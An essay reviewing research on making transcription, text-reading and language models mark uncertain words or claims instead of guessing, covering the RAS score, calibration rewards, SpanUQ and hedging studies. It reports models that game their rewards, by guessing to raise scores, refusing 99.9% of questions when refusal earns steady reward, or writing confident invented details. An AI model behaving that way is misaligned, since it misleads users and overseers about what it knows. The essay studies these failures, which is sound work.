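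These detectors judge a whole clip or answer, so they don't mark which word is doubtful, as a transcriber does with a bracket. Very short inventions are especially hard to catch. Jasiński and colleagues tried three kinds of detector, and the 12% of inventions that all three missed were almost all single words such as "was" or "the". Detectors could miss an invented "not" in the same way, though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

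## How can a transcribing model be trained to leave gaps?

Human transcribers mark gaps that speech models could learn from, but developers may filter out the marked passages. Transcribers for *VAANI* (2026), a collection of speech from across India, mark words as [unintelligible] or [inaudible], and the project rejects any segment with more than 25% of its words marked. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, trained a detector of recognition errors and left out every speaking turn that contained a word marked unintelligible. Both choices make sense, because a model can't be taught a word that nobody could make out, but they also remove examples of how a careful transcriber marks the hardest passages.

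To train a model to leave gaps, a developer has to add a placeholder to its vocabulary and give the model an incentive to use it. Huang and colleagues did both in April 2026, when they devised a measure called the Reliability-Aware Score (RAS) and used it to train a small version of Whisper.

### A score that prefers a gap to an error

The formula gives credit for correct words and subtracts a cost for everything else:

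RAS = (correct words − edit cost) / words in the correct text

Each wrong, missing or extra word adds 1 to the edit cost. A placeholder adds a smaller amount, α (alpha), for every word it covers. Huang and colleagues set α to about 0.51. These are the scores for several transcripts of "the patient takes fifteen milligrams daily":

| Transcript | Correct words | Edit cost | RAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
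| the patient takes fifteen milligrams daily | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| the patient takes ____ milligrams daily | 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| the patient takes fifty milligrams daily | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| the patient takes milligrams daily | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| the patient takes ____ daily | 4 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| ____ | 0 | 3.04 | −0.51 |

Word error rate (WER) scores a gap in place of the dose the same as a dose that is too high. Under RAS, the gap scores better, and omitting the dose without marking a gap scores as badly as writing the wrong dose, a penalty AHDI would presumably support. A placeholder that also replaces "milligrams" scores worse than the wrong dose, so RAS rewards the model for keeping its gaps narrow.

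However, RAS weights every word equally, so a transcript whose only error is a missing "the" scores 0.67, the same as one that lists more than three times the correct dose.

The score also merges neighbouring placeholders into one before counting, so a model scores no higher for showing whether it missed one word or ten. In Jefferson's transcripts, the width of the parentheses shows how much speech was missed.

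### How the researchers chose the price of a gap

Huang and colleagues wanted α to reflect what people think of gaps, so they ran a listening test with clips of medical speech and noisy meetings. For each clip, participants saw two transcripts. One contained ordinary recognition errors. In the other, placeholders replaced the errors and a few correct words, to imitate a somewhat overcautious system. Participants chose the transcript they considered more reliable or said they couldn't decide.

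The researchers collected 980 usable choices from 42 people. They assumed that the larger the difference in RAS between two transcripts, the more often people would prefer the higher-scoring one. Under that assumption, an α of 0.5064 best fitted the choices.

This supports the number less than it appears to. At that α, the two versions of a clip differ by only 0.046 on average, so the researchers' formula gives each a nearly equal chance of being chosen. Participants therefore seem to have been split almost evenly. If they had strongly preferred the gaps, the fit would have produced a lower α.

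The participants could also see the correct transcript. "Fifty milligrams" can't mislead someone who is looking at "fifteen milligrams", so they may have judged silent errors too leniently. A nurse reading a chart doesn't have the correct version and might give up much more to avoid a wrong one.

### The guessing threshold that follows from the formula

Huang and colleagues don't say how sure a model should be before it writes a word, but the formula implies an answer. Suppose the model's best guess at a word has probability *p* of being right. A right guess adds 1 to the top of the fraction and a wrong one subtracts 1, so guessing adds an average of 2*p* − 1. A placeholder subtracts α. Guessing is better when:

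2*p* − 1 > −α, or *p* > (1 − α) / 2

With α at 0.5064, the threshold is about 25%. This fits the experiments, in which the researchers replaced low-confidence words with placeholders and found that the cutoff with the highest RAS was typically between 10% and 30%.

If a model trained on RAS can't tell "fifteen" from "fifty" and gives each an even chance, it should write one of them without marking the guess to maximize its reward.

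A threshold of 25% might suit a search index, where correct words help someone find the recording and a wrong word does little harm. It is far too low for a record that people rely on, and well below Atomic Scribe's 95%.

No choice of α fixes this. Even if placeholders carried no penalty, the threshold would rise only to 50%. To reach 95% with the present α, the penalty for a wrong word would have to be about 29 instead of 1. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trains models to answer questions or say "I don't know", suggests a penalty of 100 for wrong answers in medical diagnosis. By Chow's rule, a model should then answer only when it is at least 99% sure. A hospital could adapt RAS in the same way and penalize a wrong number more than a wrong "a" or "the".

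### Teaching the model where it goes wrong

Training has two stages. In the first, Whisper transcribes recordings whose correct text is known, and a program compares its transcript with that text. The program keeps the words Whisper got right and puts placeholders where Whisper wrote a wrong word, added one or left one out. If Whisper transcribes the example sentence as "the patient takes fifty milligrams", the training text becomes "the patient takes ____ milligrams ____". Whisper is then trained to produce that text from the same recording.

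The training text never contains the word "fifteen", so this stage mainly teaches the model where it tends to make errors. Its advantage over any rule for human transcribers is that the marks come from the correct transcript, not from a feeling of doubt. The model can therefore learn to leave gaps even for errors it makes with confidence, if those errors follow a pattern.

A model that copies these examples should write a placeholder when its best guess at a word is more likely to be wrong than right. This is a confidence threshold of roughly 50%, about twice as high as the one RAS implies.

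The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight transcripts of each recording, and the training program calculates the RAS of each, compares them and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its first-stage version. If the arithmetic above is right, this stage should make the model guess more.

### What the training achieved

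The researchers tested the model on English audiobooks and on speech that switches between English and Mandarin:

| Version of Whisper | RAS, clean English | RAS, mixed languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.860 | −0.109 |
| Placeholders for low-confidence words | 0.865 | −0.065 |
| After the first training stage | 0.870 | 0.405 |
| After both stages | 0.881 | 0.479 |
| Placeholders on exactly the unchanged model's errors | 0.903 | 0.377 |

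The last row shows how much perfect marking would help if the model recognized speech no better than before. This method can't be used in practice, because it needs the correct transcript to locate the errors. On clean English, the trained model got about half the benefit of perfect marking, and the confidence cutoff got about a tenth.

Training helped more when the audio was noisy. On clean audiobook recordings, the trained model scored only 0.02 higher than unchanged Whisper, but when the researchers added hiss as loud as the speech, it scored 0.27 higher. They had trained the model on the same kind of hiss at the same four levels used in the test, so other sounds, such as a slammed door or a second speaker, might be harder for it to handle.

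Much of the gain on mixed-language speech, which looks like the most impressive result, has nothing to do with gaps. The trained model scored higher than the unchanged model would have if it had marked all its errors perfectly, which is possible only if training also helped it recognise more words. It got 74% of words right, up from 59%. Each word that changes from wrong to right adds 2 to the top of the fraction, so this improvement explains about half of the gain. The unchanged model also added at least 28 extra words for every 100 that people said, and the rest of the gain could come from the trained model adding fewer.

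The study did not include a Whisper model trained on the same recordings without placeholders, a comparison that would settle this. It also used Whisper-Tiny, the smallest version, which makes many errors that larger models don't. A better recogniser has fewer errors to mark, and those that remain may be harder to predict.

Reinforcement learning made the model guess more. On mixed-language speech, the second stage raised the share of correct words from 65% to 74%, but it also raised the edit cost from 0.25 to 0.29 per word. Huang and colleagues explain that the model learned to make some additional errors in exchange for more correct words, a trade-off that a 25% threshold rewards.

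After the second stage, the model may have almost stopped leaving gaps on this speech. After the first stage, 35 of every 100 words were wrong, missing or under a placeholder. Without placeholders, the edit cost would have been at least 0.35, but it was 0.25, so placeholders must have covered at least 20 of every 100 words. After the second stage, 26 of every 100 words weren't correct and the edit cost was 0.29, which is compatible with no placeholders at all. The model may still have left some, since extra words could have raised the cost. The published figures for this model contain an error: 0.739 minus 0.294 is 0.445, not 0.479. Correcting any one of the three numbers leads to much the same conclusion.

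The study doesn't report how often the unmarked words are wrong, which is what a reader would mainly want to know. RAS can rise because a model places its gaps better, recognizes speech better or guesses more successfully, but only the first makes the gaps more informative.

### Finding the doubtful words more accurately

The confidence cutoff in this comparison was probably a weak baseline. Parashar and colleagues tested several ways of finding errors in the output of an Nvidia recogniser, including entropy, which measures how widely the recogniser spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They set each detector so that 70% of the tokens it flagged were real errors. On recordings of meetings, entropy found 4% of the errors, an earlier trained detector found 25%, and their own found 33%. On recordings of dinner parties, one of their four collections, entropy did slightly better than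 their detector at this setting.

Parashar and colleagues' system asks the speaker about a doubtful span instead of leaving a gap. When the detector finds one, the system quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them, much as the California reporter reads back the last clear passage. A language model then changes only the doubtful span, so the repetition can't introduce errors elsewhere. With a limit on interruptions and repeated words, the system reduced WER by up to 24%.

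The researchers had recordings of the same speech from a distant microphone and a close one. In the training examples, they marked a word as worth asking about if its transcription from the close recording was different. The detector therefore learns to ignore errors that repetition wouldn't fix, such as "their" for "there".

### Letters on a damaged page

Page-reading models can mark doubt letter by letter. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a model on images of receipts, identity cards and other documents with parts blurred or covered. It has to treat each letter in one of three ways:

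| Condition of the letter | What the model should do |
| --- | --- |
| Clear | Copy it |
| Partly hidden, but a person could still read it | Tag it as unclear, and keep it in the final text |
| Unreadable | Leave a space |

In one example, the word "Beautiful" has its "e" partly hidden and its "ti" covered. The model should list six letters as clear and one as unclear, and leave a space for the two covered letters. A papyrologist would put a dot under the "e" and use square brackets for the missing letters.

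A space is a poor gap mark, though. "Beau ful" looks odd enough to make a reader stop, but a missing digit can go unnoticed. If a stain covers the last digit of "150 mg", the correct output under this rule is "15" followed by a space, which looks like a complete dose. The partly hidden letters also appear in the final text without their tags, so readers who receive only that text can't tell which letters were doubtful. A visible sign for each missing letter would solve the first problem with almost no extra effort.

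As with RAS, training started with worked examples and continued with reinforcement learning. The reward has separate parts for the clear letters, the unclear letters and the final text. On 400 test images, the trained model averaged 58 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models, averaged 35, and GPT-4o averaged 30. With worked examples alone, the trained model averaged 52.

Those comparisons make the trained model look better than it is. GPT-4o scored only 23 on the clear letters, although it reads ordinary text about as well as the trained model. It may have had more trouble sorting letters into lists, an unfamiliar task, than reading them.

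The tests of the reward itself are more informative:

| Parts of the reward used | Score on clear letters | Score on unclear letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear letters only | 51 | 44 |
| Final text only | 51 | 54 |
| All three | 55 | 61 |

After training on worked examples, the model scored 57 on the unclear letters. It did worse on them after further training that rewarded only its work on the clear letters. It seems a model can lose the habit of marking doubt if later training doesn't reward it.

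### Rewards with no place for a gap

Most recognisers have no placeholder, and a common way to improve them is reinforcement learning that rewards a low WER. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded in Sound*, point out that such a reward compares the output only with a reference transcript, not with the audio. A word the model guesses correctly from the rest of the sentence gets the same reward as one it recognised from the audio, so the model can learn to rely on context and will then invent words when the sound is poor. RAS has the same weakness, since it doesn't check the audio either.

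During training, a second model scored how well each transcript fitted the sound, and a better fit raised the transcript's reward. This second model matches letters to sounds and holds comparatively little information about which words usually follow one another. On meetings recorded with a distant microphone, the retrained recogniser added 22% fewer extra words than one trained on word error rate (WER) alone, and its WER fell from 35.9% to 34.7%.

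It also left out 320 more spoken words in a test of about 78,000. Training with the judge gave the model some restraint, but it had no placeholder for words it couldn't make out, so it could only omit them without marking the gap. When the team replaced the speech with unintelligible noise of similar loudness and rhythm, the model still wrote between one and two words per clip on average.

Tang and Shin (October 2026) had the opposite aim. In *Hawkeye*, they trained a model of the same name to use context to read text that is too small or blurred for other models. They asked people to film packaging, books and signs for about eight seconds while walking backwards. The text is clear in the first frame, so that frame provides the correct transcript for later ones, where the letters may be only a few pixels high.

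Hawkeye's reward measures the overlap between the model's words and the label's words, ignoring their order:

Score = 2 × matching words / (words written + words on the label)

The formula has no term for a gap. It also implies a guessing threshold, which works out as half of the score the model would get without the guess. Suppose a label has ten words and everything the model has written so far is right:

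| Words the model has right | Score so far | Score if the next guess is right | Score if it is wrong | Guessing pays above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 9% |

The less the model can read, the more it gains from guessing. A human transcriber should guess less as the text gets harder to read, because there is less context to guess from. Tang and Shin acknowledge a related problem. Each label applies to a whole video, so it may include words that a later frame no longer shows, and the model is then rewarded for writing words that aren't visible.

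On text up to 20 pixels high, the larger version of Hawkeye scored 10 points above the model it was built from, and 4 to 6 points above GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models. It also fell into fewer endless repetitions. Excluding those repetitions, 25% of the words it wrote for such text weren't on the label, compared with 21% before training, a difference small enough to be chance. Training therefore made the model read more, but didn't make its individual words more trustworthy.

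GPT-5 behaved more like a cautious transcriber. Only 6% of the words it returned weren't on the label, but it returned nothing for 14.5% of the frames. For someone checking a medicine bottle, getting no text is probably better than getting wrong text, though a partial reading with gaps would be better still.

In one of the paper's examples, Hawkeye transcribed all of a small, blurry nutrition panel, while the original model stopped after the calories. Hawkeye gave the serving size as 20 grams and the carbohydrate per serving as 35 grams. At least one of those numbers is almost certainly wrong, but a blind user of smart glasses, one of the people Tang and Shin hope to help, would hear both stated with equal confidence. It's fine for Hawkeye to use context, but its training gives it no way to mark what it has inferred, as papyrologists do with brackets.

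### When leaving gaps becomes the easy way out

If training scores gaps too leniently, a model can earn its reward by over-marking, which means leaving gaps where it could have been right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from training models to search for information and answer questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05. The model trained this way refused 99.9% of the questions and got none right. An identical model trained with no reward for refusing got 49% right.

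Answering would have earned that model almost ten times as much reward as refusing. But a model that hasn't been trained to search rarely succeeds at first, while a refusal always earns its reward. Once the model refuses nearly every question, it no longer gets the practice that would make answering worthwhile. When Zhang and colleagues showed the model examples of good searches first, it refused only 24% of questions, even with a refusal reward four times as large. This supports the order used by Huang and colleagues and by He and colleagues, who trained with examples first and rewards second.

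Penalties for wrong answers can have a similar effect. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens when answering every question would lose points on average. The model should learn to abstain only on hard questions, but its tendency to abstain is partly shared across questions, so each penalty on a hard question also makes it slightly less likely to answer an easy one. As it answers less often, it gets less feedback that could correct this, and the usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, also weakens.

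Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching the training curve would see steady improvement. In Che and colleagues' tests, it took no more than ten training steps for models to stop answering questions they could still solve.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that increasing the penalty changed the model's behavior abruptly. When the penalty was below a critical size, the model kept answering, even on most of the problems where it should have abstained. At four times that size, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before.

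RAS gives a model little reason to leave everything blank, because it is so lenient. A transcript that is one big gap scores −0.51, lower than unchanged Whisper-Tiny, which scores 0.86 on clean English and −0.11 on mixed-language speech. The penalty for a placeholder also grows with every word it covers, so using one placeholder for a whole sentence doesn't lower the penalty.

A stricter reward would remove this protection. Suppose a right word earned 1 point, a gap 0 and a wrong word −19, which gives the 95% threshold. Whisper-Tiny gets about 94% of words right on clean English, so it would lose an average of 0.28 points per word by writing everything. Che and colleagues expect a collapse in that situation. Their analysis covers whole answers rather than single words, so a transcribing model might behave differently, but raising the penalty until it matches a professional rule looks risky.

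Designers have tried several other ways to keep a model from marking too many letters as unreadable. A program by He and colleagues compares the model's counts of clear, unclear and lost letters with the true counts for each training image, and reduces the whole reward if they don't match. A model that calls everything unreadable therefore loses points even for the letters it sorted correctly. This is the most direct protection against over-marking, but it requires a record of every letter's condition, which the researchers had because they had damaged the images themselves.

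Zhang and colleagues first measure how often the model gets each question right, then reward it less for refusing questions it can usually answer. They reduce the reward for refusing further whenever refusals become more common than expected. With the best setting, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%.

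*VAANI*'s 25% limit is a cruder safeguard for human transcribers. Like a cap on blanks, it can encourage guessing. But the project can discard a bad segment, which a hospital can't do with a patient's dictation.

Che and colleagues propose to stop rewarding abstention. Their model always gives an answer, along with an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Training rewards correct answers and accurate estimates, and the user decides afterwards which answers to hide. Since the model never abstains during training, it can't learn to abstain too much.

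For transcription, this would mean a model that gives a word and a probability everywhere, with ordinary software adding the gaps later. Using the same model, a hospital could hide every dose with a probability below 99%, and a podcast could show every word above 50%. Che and colleagues tested the idea on question answering, where it improved accuracy and calibration and led models to answer more often than those trained with a penalty. But people can only choose a sensible cutoff for a transcript if the probabilities stay accurate on bad recordings.

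## Can a model mark doubt when it writes from memory?

A language model that answers from memory, using only what it learned in training, has no equivalent of the recording that a transcriber can replay to check a doubtful word. The uncertainty is about facts instead of sounds, so anyone who wants to resolve it has to look the fact up elsewhere.

An answer written from memory also has no agreed list of words it should contain. A transcript should contain every word the witness spoke, so a missing word leaves a gap in a definite place. But a model writing a biography can leave out a birth date it is unsure of, and the reader won't know that anything is missing. This makes coverage hard to measure, because nobody can list all the cases.

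### A sure claim beside an unsure one

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, give the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The year should be 1903. Their system, SpanUQ, scores the uncertainty of each span from 0 to 1. It gives "Polish physicist" 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81.

A single score for the whole sentence comes to 0.52, but a reader can't tell from it what to check. Scoring every token separately is also confusing. "Physicist" is correct but gets a moderate score because the sentence could easily have continued with another word.

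A model that doubts the year could end the sentence in several ways:

| What the model writes | What the reader can tell |
| --- | --- |
| "...won the Nobel Prize in 1901." | Nothing is in doubt |
| "...won the Nobel Prize in 1901 (?)." | The year is in doubt |
| "...won the Nobel Prize in ____." | The year is missing |
| "...won the Nobel Prize in the early 1900s." | Nothing is in doubt, and the claim is true |
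| "...won the Nobel Prize." | Nothing is in doubt, and the claim is true |
| "...in 1901. Some details may be wrong." | Something is in doubt, but not what |

A court transcriber couldn't use the fourth or fifth version, because the witness said a particular year. For a model writing from memory, both versions are reasonable unless the user asked for the year. The last version is the weakest because it casts as much doubt on Curie's nationality as on the date.

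### Scoring every claim in one pass

SpanUQ, from July 2026, is a probe with about 25 million parameters, and it leaves the language model itself unchanged. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the model's internal states for each token of the answer from three layers and averages them. In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, these are layers 22, 24 and 26, where the signs of uncertainty are strongest.
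2. It runs 32 searches through the answer at once, each looking for one span. A typical answer has about 15 spans, so many searches find nothing.
3. For each search, it estimates where the span starts and ends, whether it is a real span, and how uncertain it is.
4. It feeds these estimates back through the same network for a second look. The final score is 70% the second estimate and 30% the first.

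The large model runs only once, and the probe adds less than 3% to the running time. The searches run in parallel, so two spans can overlap, which is useful when one word belongs to two claims.

To train the probe, the researchers needed spans with known uncertainty. They collected answers to 20,000 prompts, including trivia questions and requests for explanations and biographies. For each prompt, Qwen3-14B wrote one main answer and 20 more with some randomness added. A language model then split the main answer into claims and checked each claim against the other 20 answers. The label ignores answers that don't mention the claim:

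Uncertainty = contradictions / (contradictions + agreements)

Suppose 13 of the 20 answers give a different year for Curie's prize, 3 also say 1901, and 4 give no year. The label for "1901" is then 13/16, or 0.81.

The label measures how consistently the model repeats a claim, since this method uses no encyclopedia or search engine. Consistency is a fairly good guide to whether the claim is true. Five people judged 2,000 spans as correct or incorrect, and their verdicts matched the labels 89% of the time. They found errors in 5.8% of the spans with the lowest labels and 87.6% of those with the highest.

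The labels have two weaknesses. An error that the model repeats in every answer gets a label of 0, as if it were certain knowledge. The researchers also dropped any claim that none of the other 20 answers mentioned. This avoids treating omission as evidence, but it means the probe never trains on details that appear in only one of the 21 answers, which may well be invented.

Given one span that the other answers mostly contradicted and one that they mostly supported, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time. But it had trained on labels of the same kind, so the human judgements are a better test. The table shows the share of spans that people judged wrong after each method discarded those it found most uncertain:

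| Spans kept | SpanUQ | A simpler probe, told where the spans are | Asking the model how sure it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 80% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 16.4% |
| 60% | 7.9% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 13.5% |

In 1,000 spans, 186 would be wrong. If SpanUQ marked the 200 most uncertain, about 102 of those would be wrong, so checking every mark seems well worth a reader's effort. But 84 errors would remain among the 800 unmarked spans. Even in the 40% of spans that SpanUQ rates least uncertain, about one in sixteen is wrong, probably in part because the model makes some errors consistently.

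The last column may understate the model's ability, because the model gave one figure for the whole answer, which can't separate a correct claim from an incorrect one in the same answer. The simpler probe is a fairer comparison, and SpanUQ's lead over it is modest.

SpanUQ also found 97% of the labelled spans without help, and 86% of the spans it reported matched a labelled one. But two spans counted as a match if they shared as little as 30% of the text they covered together, so a mark might not land exactly on the doubtful word.

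A company can use SpanUQ only on a model whose internal states it can read, and it needs a new probe for each model. Software also has to turn the scores into marks, since the model still words every claim in its answer with the same confidence.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also learn to state its own doubt. Ordinary training for reasoning pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with a confidence, *q*, and changed the reward to:

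Reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, long familiar to forecasters. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | **0.36** |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
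| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model scores highest by stating the true figure, and understating it by 30 points lowers its score as much as overstating it by 30. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honesty this way a proper scoring rule.

To score highest, a model should pick the answer most likely to be right as well as state its confidence accurately. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, it scores *p*² on average, which rises with *p*. A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0, but it would then score 0, which is never higher than *p*².

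Not every proper scoring rule closes the loophole. If the developers replaced the Brier score with the logarithmic score, a model with an even chance of being right would average −0.19 by honestly reporting 50% confidence. It could score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from some questions. With ordinary training, the model got 63.0% right, and its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average, the same error it would have made by claiming to be 100% sure of every answer. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right and its confidence was off by 3 points. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the new reward reduced the confidence error from 46 points to 21, which is still large.

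A well-calibrated model may also be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 62%, but those ratings wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes. The retrained model rated a right answer higher than a wrong one 69% of the time, so its confidence was only modestly informative. *RL-ARC* (2026), a method from October, builds on the same scoring rule and also uses the confidence the model states while reasoning.

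### Learning from disagreement

A reward based on a single right or wrong answer is a crude signal, since an answer that is 60% likely to be correct counts as either a success or a failure. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, March 2026) proposes giving the model a more precise target.

They first have the model answer each training question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. That produces a number with no natural scale, so they use questions with known answers to convert it into a probability of being wrong. Finally, they train the model to state this probability after a single answer:

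Reward = 1 − the larger of 0.05 and the distance from the target

If the target is 0.30 and the model outputs 0.50, it scores 0.80. Any output within 0.05 of the target gets the maximum score, 0.95, so meaningless precision doesn't raise the score.

The researchers compared this with a reward based on the Brier score, again using a 7-billion-parameter model:

| | Untrained | Brier reward | New method |
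| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average calibration error, factual questions | 42% | 16% | 7% |
| Average calibration error, maths problems | 32% | 33% | 3% |
| Right and wrong answers ranked correctly, factual questions | 52% | 83% | 82% |
| Right and wrong answers ranked correctly, maths problems | 54% | 67% | 67% |

The calibration on the maths problems is impressive because the model had not trained on them. But the new method was no better than the Brier reward at telling right answers from wrong ones. For marking doubt, that ability matters at least as much as calibration, because it determines which answers are marked as doubtful. Calibration mainly helps someone choose a sensible threshold for marking them.

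The model produces its number in a separate step, after it has finished the answer. This protects the quality of the answer, but the doubt is then recorded outside the text and applies to the answer as a whole.

### Doubt inside long answers

A single confidence score isn't much use for a biography with forty facts. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to reward a model for expressing doubt in ordinary prose, where it might write "I am certain" in one sentence and give a 30% chance in the next. They counted a text as calibrated if people who read it make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions.

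Training began with the model writing many paragraphs on the same subject. Another model merged these into one, expressing confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. After training on such summaries, the model wrote its own paragraphs, and a simulated reader used them to answer a question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer. For example, if the reader of a clinical note assigns a probability of 80% to the true diagnosis, the reward is −0.22, but at 20% it is −1.61.

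The trained model was about as accurate as models trained only to be factual, and much better calibrated. Unlike scoring claims one by one, this method penalizes vague hedges that don't help the reader. But the model learns to suit a simulated reader, who may interpret "fairly sure" differently from a real one.

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closer to a transcriber's marks. They split a model's answers into single claims, checked each against sources such as Wikipedia, and rewrote some of the false ones as specific doubts, such as "I am not sure when [a person] was born." They first trained the model on these corrected answers. They then trained it to prefer the corrected answers to the originals, and the originals to versions that expressed doubt about true claims and left the false ones unchanged. The training therefore penalizes unnecessary doubt as well as unmarked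 guesses.

These are the results for biographies. The last row is a rough estimate calculated from the first two:

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of confident claims that were right | 52% → 71% | 39% → 65% |
| Wrong claims per biography | 20.4 → 4.8 | 27.9 → 6.5 |
| Right claims per biography | 22 → 12 | 18 → 12 |

The models made about a quarter as many errors but seem to have stated fewer true facts. Yang and colleagues consider the answers about as comprehensive as before, which may be fair if expressing doubt about a detail, as in "I am not sure when she was born," counts as covering it.

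To check whether the doubts were well placed, the researchers turned each one into a short question and counted the doubt as justified if the model answered wrongly. On biographies, 71% of Llama's doubts and 81% of Mistral's were justified and specific enough to be useful. On a broader set of topics, only about half were, so a reader would have had little reason to treat "I am not sure" as a warning about that particular fact.

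### Keeping confidence separate from content

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, applied the Brier reward to every claim in long answers, and about 95% of the model's stated confidences ended up above 0.9.

They suggest two reasons. As training makes more of the claims true, the model can express high confidence in every claim and usually be right. The training method also compares whole answers, which contain different claims. An answer usually wins because its facts are better, so the model learns little about whether its confidence was right.

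They solved this by training the two skills separately. First, they showed the model pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences, so that only the confidence could explain why one was better. Then they rewarded true claims while protecting the confidence figures from further changes. In this last stage, each claim scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, with 0.6 subtracted either way, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right.

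On one benchmark, 84% of the resulting model's claims were true, compared with 77% for an earlier method that rewarded factual accuracy but ignored confidence. On biographies, the figures were 66% and 47%. Its confidence estimates improved less consistently. On biographies, they separated true claims from false ones slightly less well than simple token probabilities from the untrained model did.

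When someone uses the system, software removes the claims that fall below a chosen confidence threshold, and a model writes the final text from the rest, with a confidence score after each claim. The reader can see the confidence in each remaining claim, but not what the software removed. AHDI's warning against closing up the space applies here. If a user asks when a person was born and the date falls below the threshold, a sentence saying so would be more useful than a biography that omits the date without comment.

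*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) also separates the confidence score from the wording. One model gives each sentence a score, and a second model then adds suitable hedges to the text. A developer can change the style for a different audience without retraining the first model.

The training aims for faithfulness, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer. The model earns extra reward if it also predicts correctly how faithful it has been. This extra reward seems to matter a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score from 0.54 to 0.51, while the version with the extra reward raised it to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help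 them.

Faithfulness is a limited goal, however, because it doesn't measure accuracy. A trained Llama model scored 0.82 for faithfulness but answered only 41% of questions correctly, compared with 78% for Gemini. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is still faithful when it states that answer as certain.

### Hedging as a habit of style

Developers need all this training because models learn phrases of doubt as they learn any other phrases, by imitating text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a model trained from scratch only on Classical Chinese.

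Researchers gave a model descriptions of 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones, and measured how surprising each text was to the model. This measure distinguished the two groups, with the invented events 2.4 times as surprising on average. Events that combined a real person with an impossible act, such as a famous poet presenting the art of flight, were 4.2 times as surprising.

The model's answers didn't reflect this. It used expressions of doubt in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of questions and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what a reader would want. The likely explanation is etiquette in the old texts, where officials often say "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident reply. The model copied this formula where it fitted the style, but had none to copy for unfamiliar subjects.

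The researchers call the reversed pattern suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. The broader result is more solid. They also tested four English and three Japanese models that had not been trained in how to respond to users, and none hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The Japanese models, which had learned partly from Wikipedia, hardly hedged. The largest English model completed a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people".

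Chen and colleagues conclude that saying "I don't know" at the right time requires explicit training. That is plausible but goes a little beyond their evidence, since the largest model had 1.6 billion parameters and they detected doubt by searching for set phrases. They also measured surprise and hedging on different prompts, so the study doesn't show high surprise and a confident answer on the same question.

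Commercial models do get such training, yet their hedges are still hard to interpret. It would be harmless for a model to use "perhaps" differently from most people if it always meant the same thing by it. Liu and Cohan (May 2026) tested whether models are this consistent in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For every phrase a model used, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing that phrase, again judged by how consistently the model gave the same answer.

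Within one set of questions, a phrase was a fairly good guide to GPT-5's actual confidence, which differed from the phrase's usual value by 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied the values from one set of questions to another, the difference rose to 0.26. Someone who had learned from trivia questions how confident GPT-5 usually is when it writes "it is likely" could be badly misled on another subject. The differences for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same confidence.

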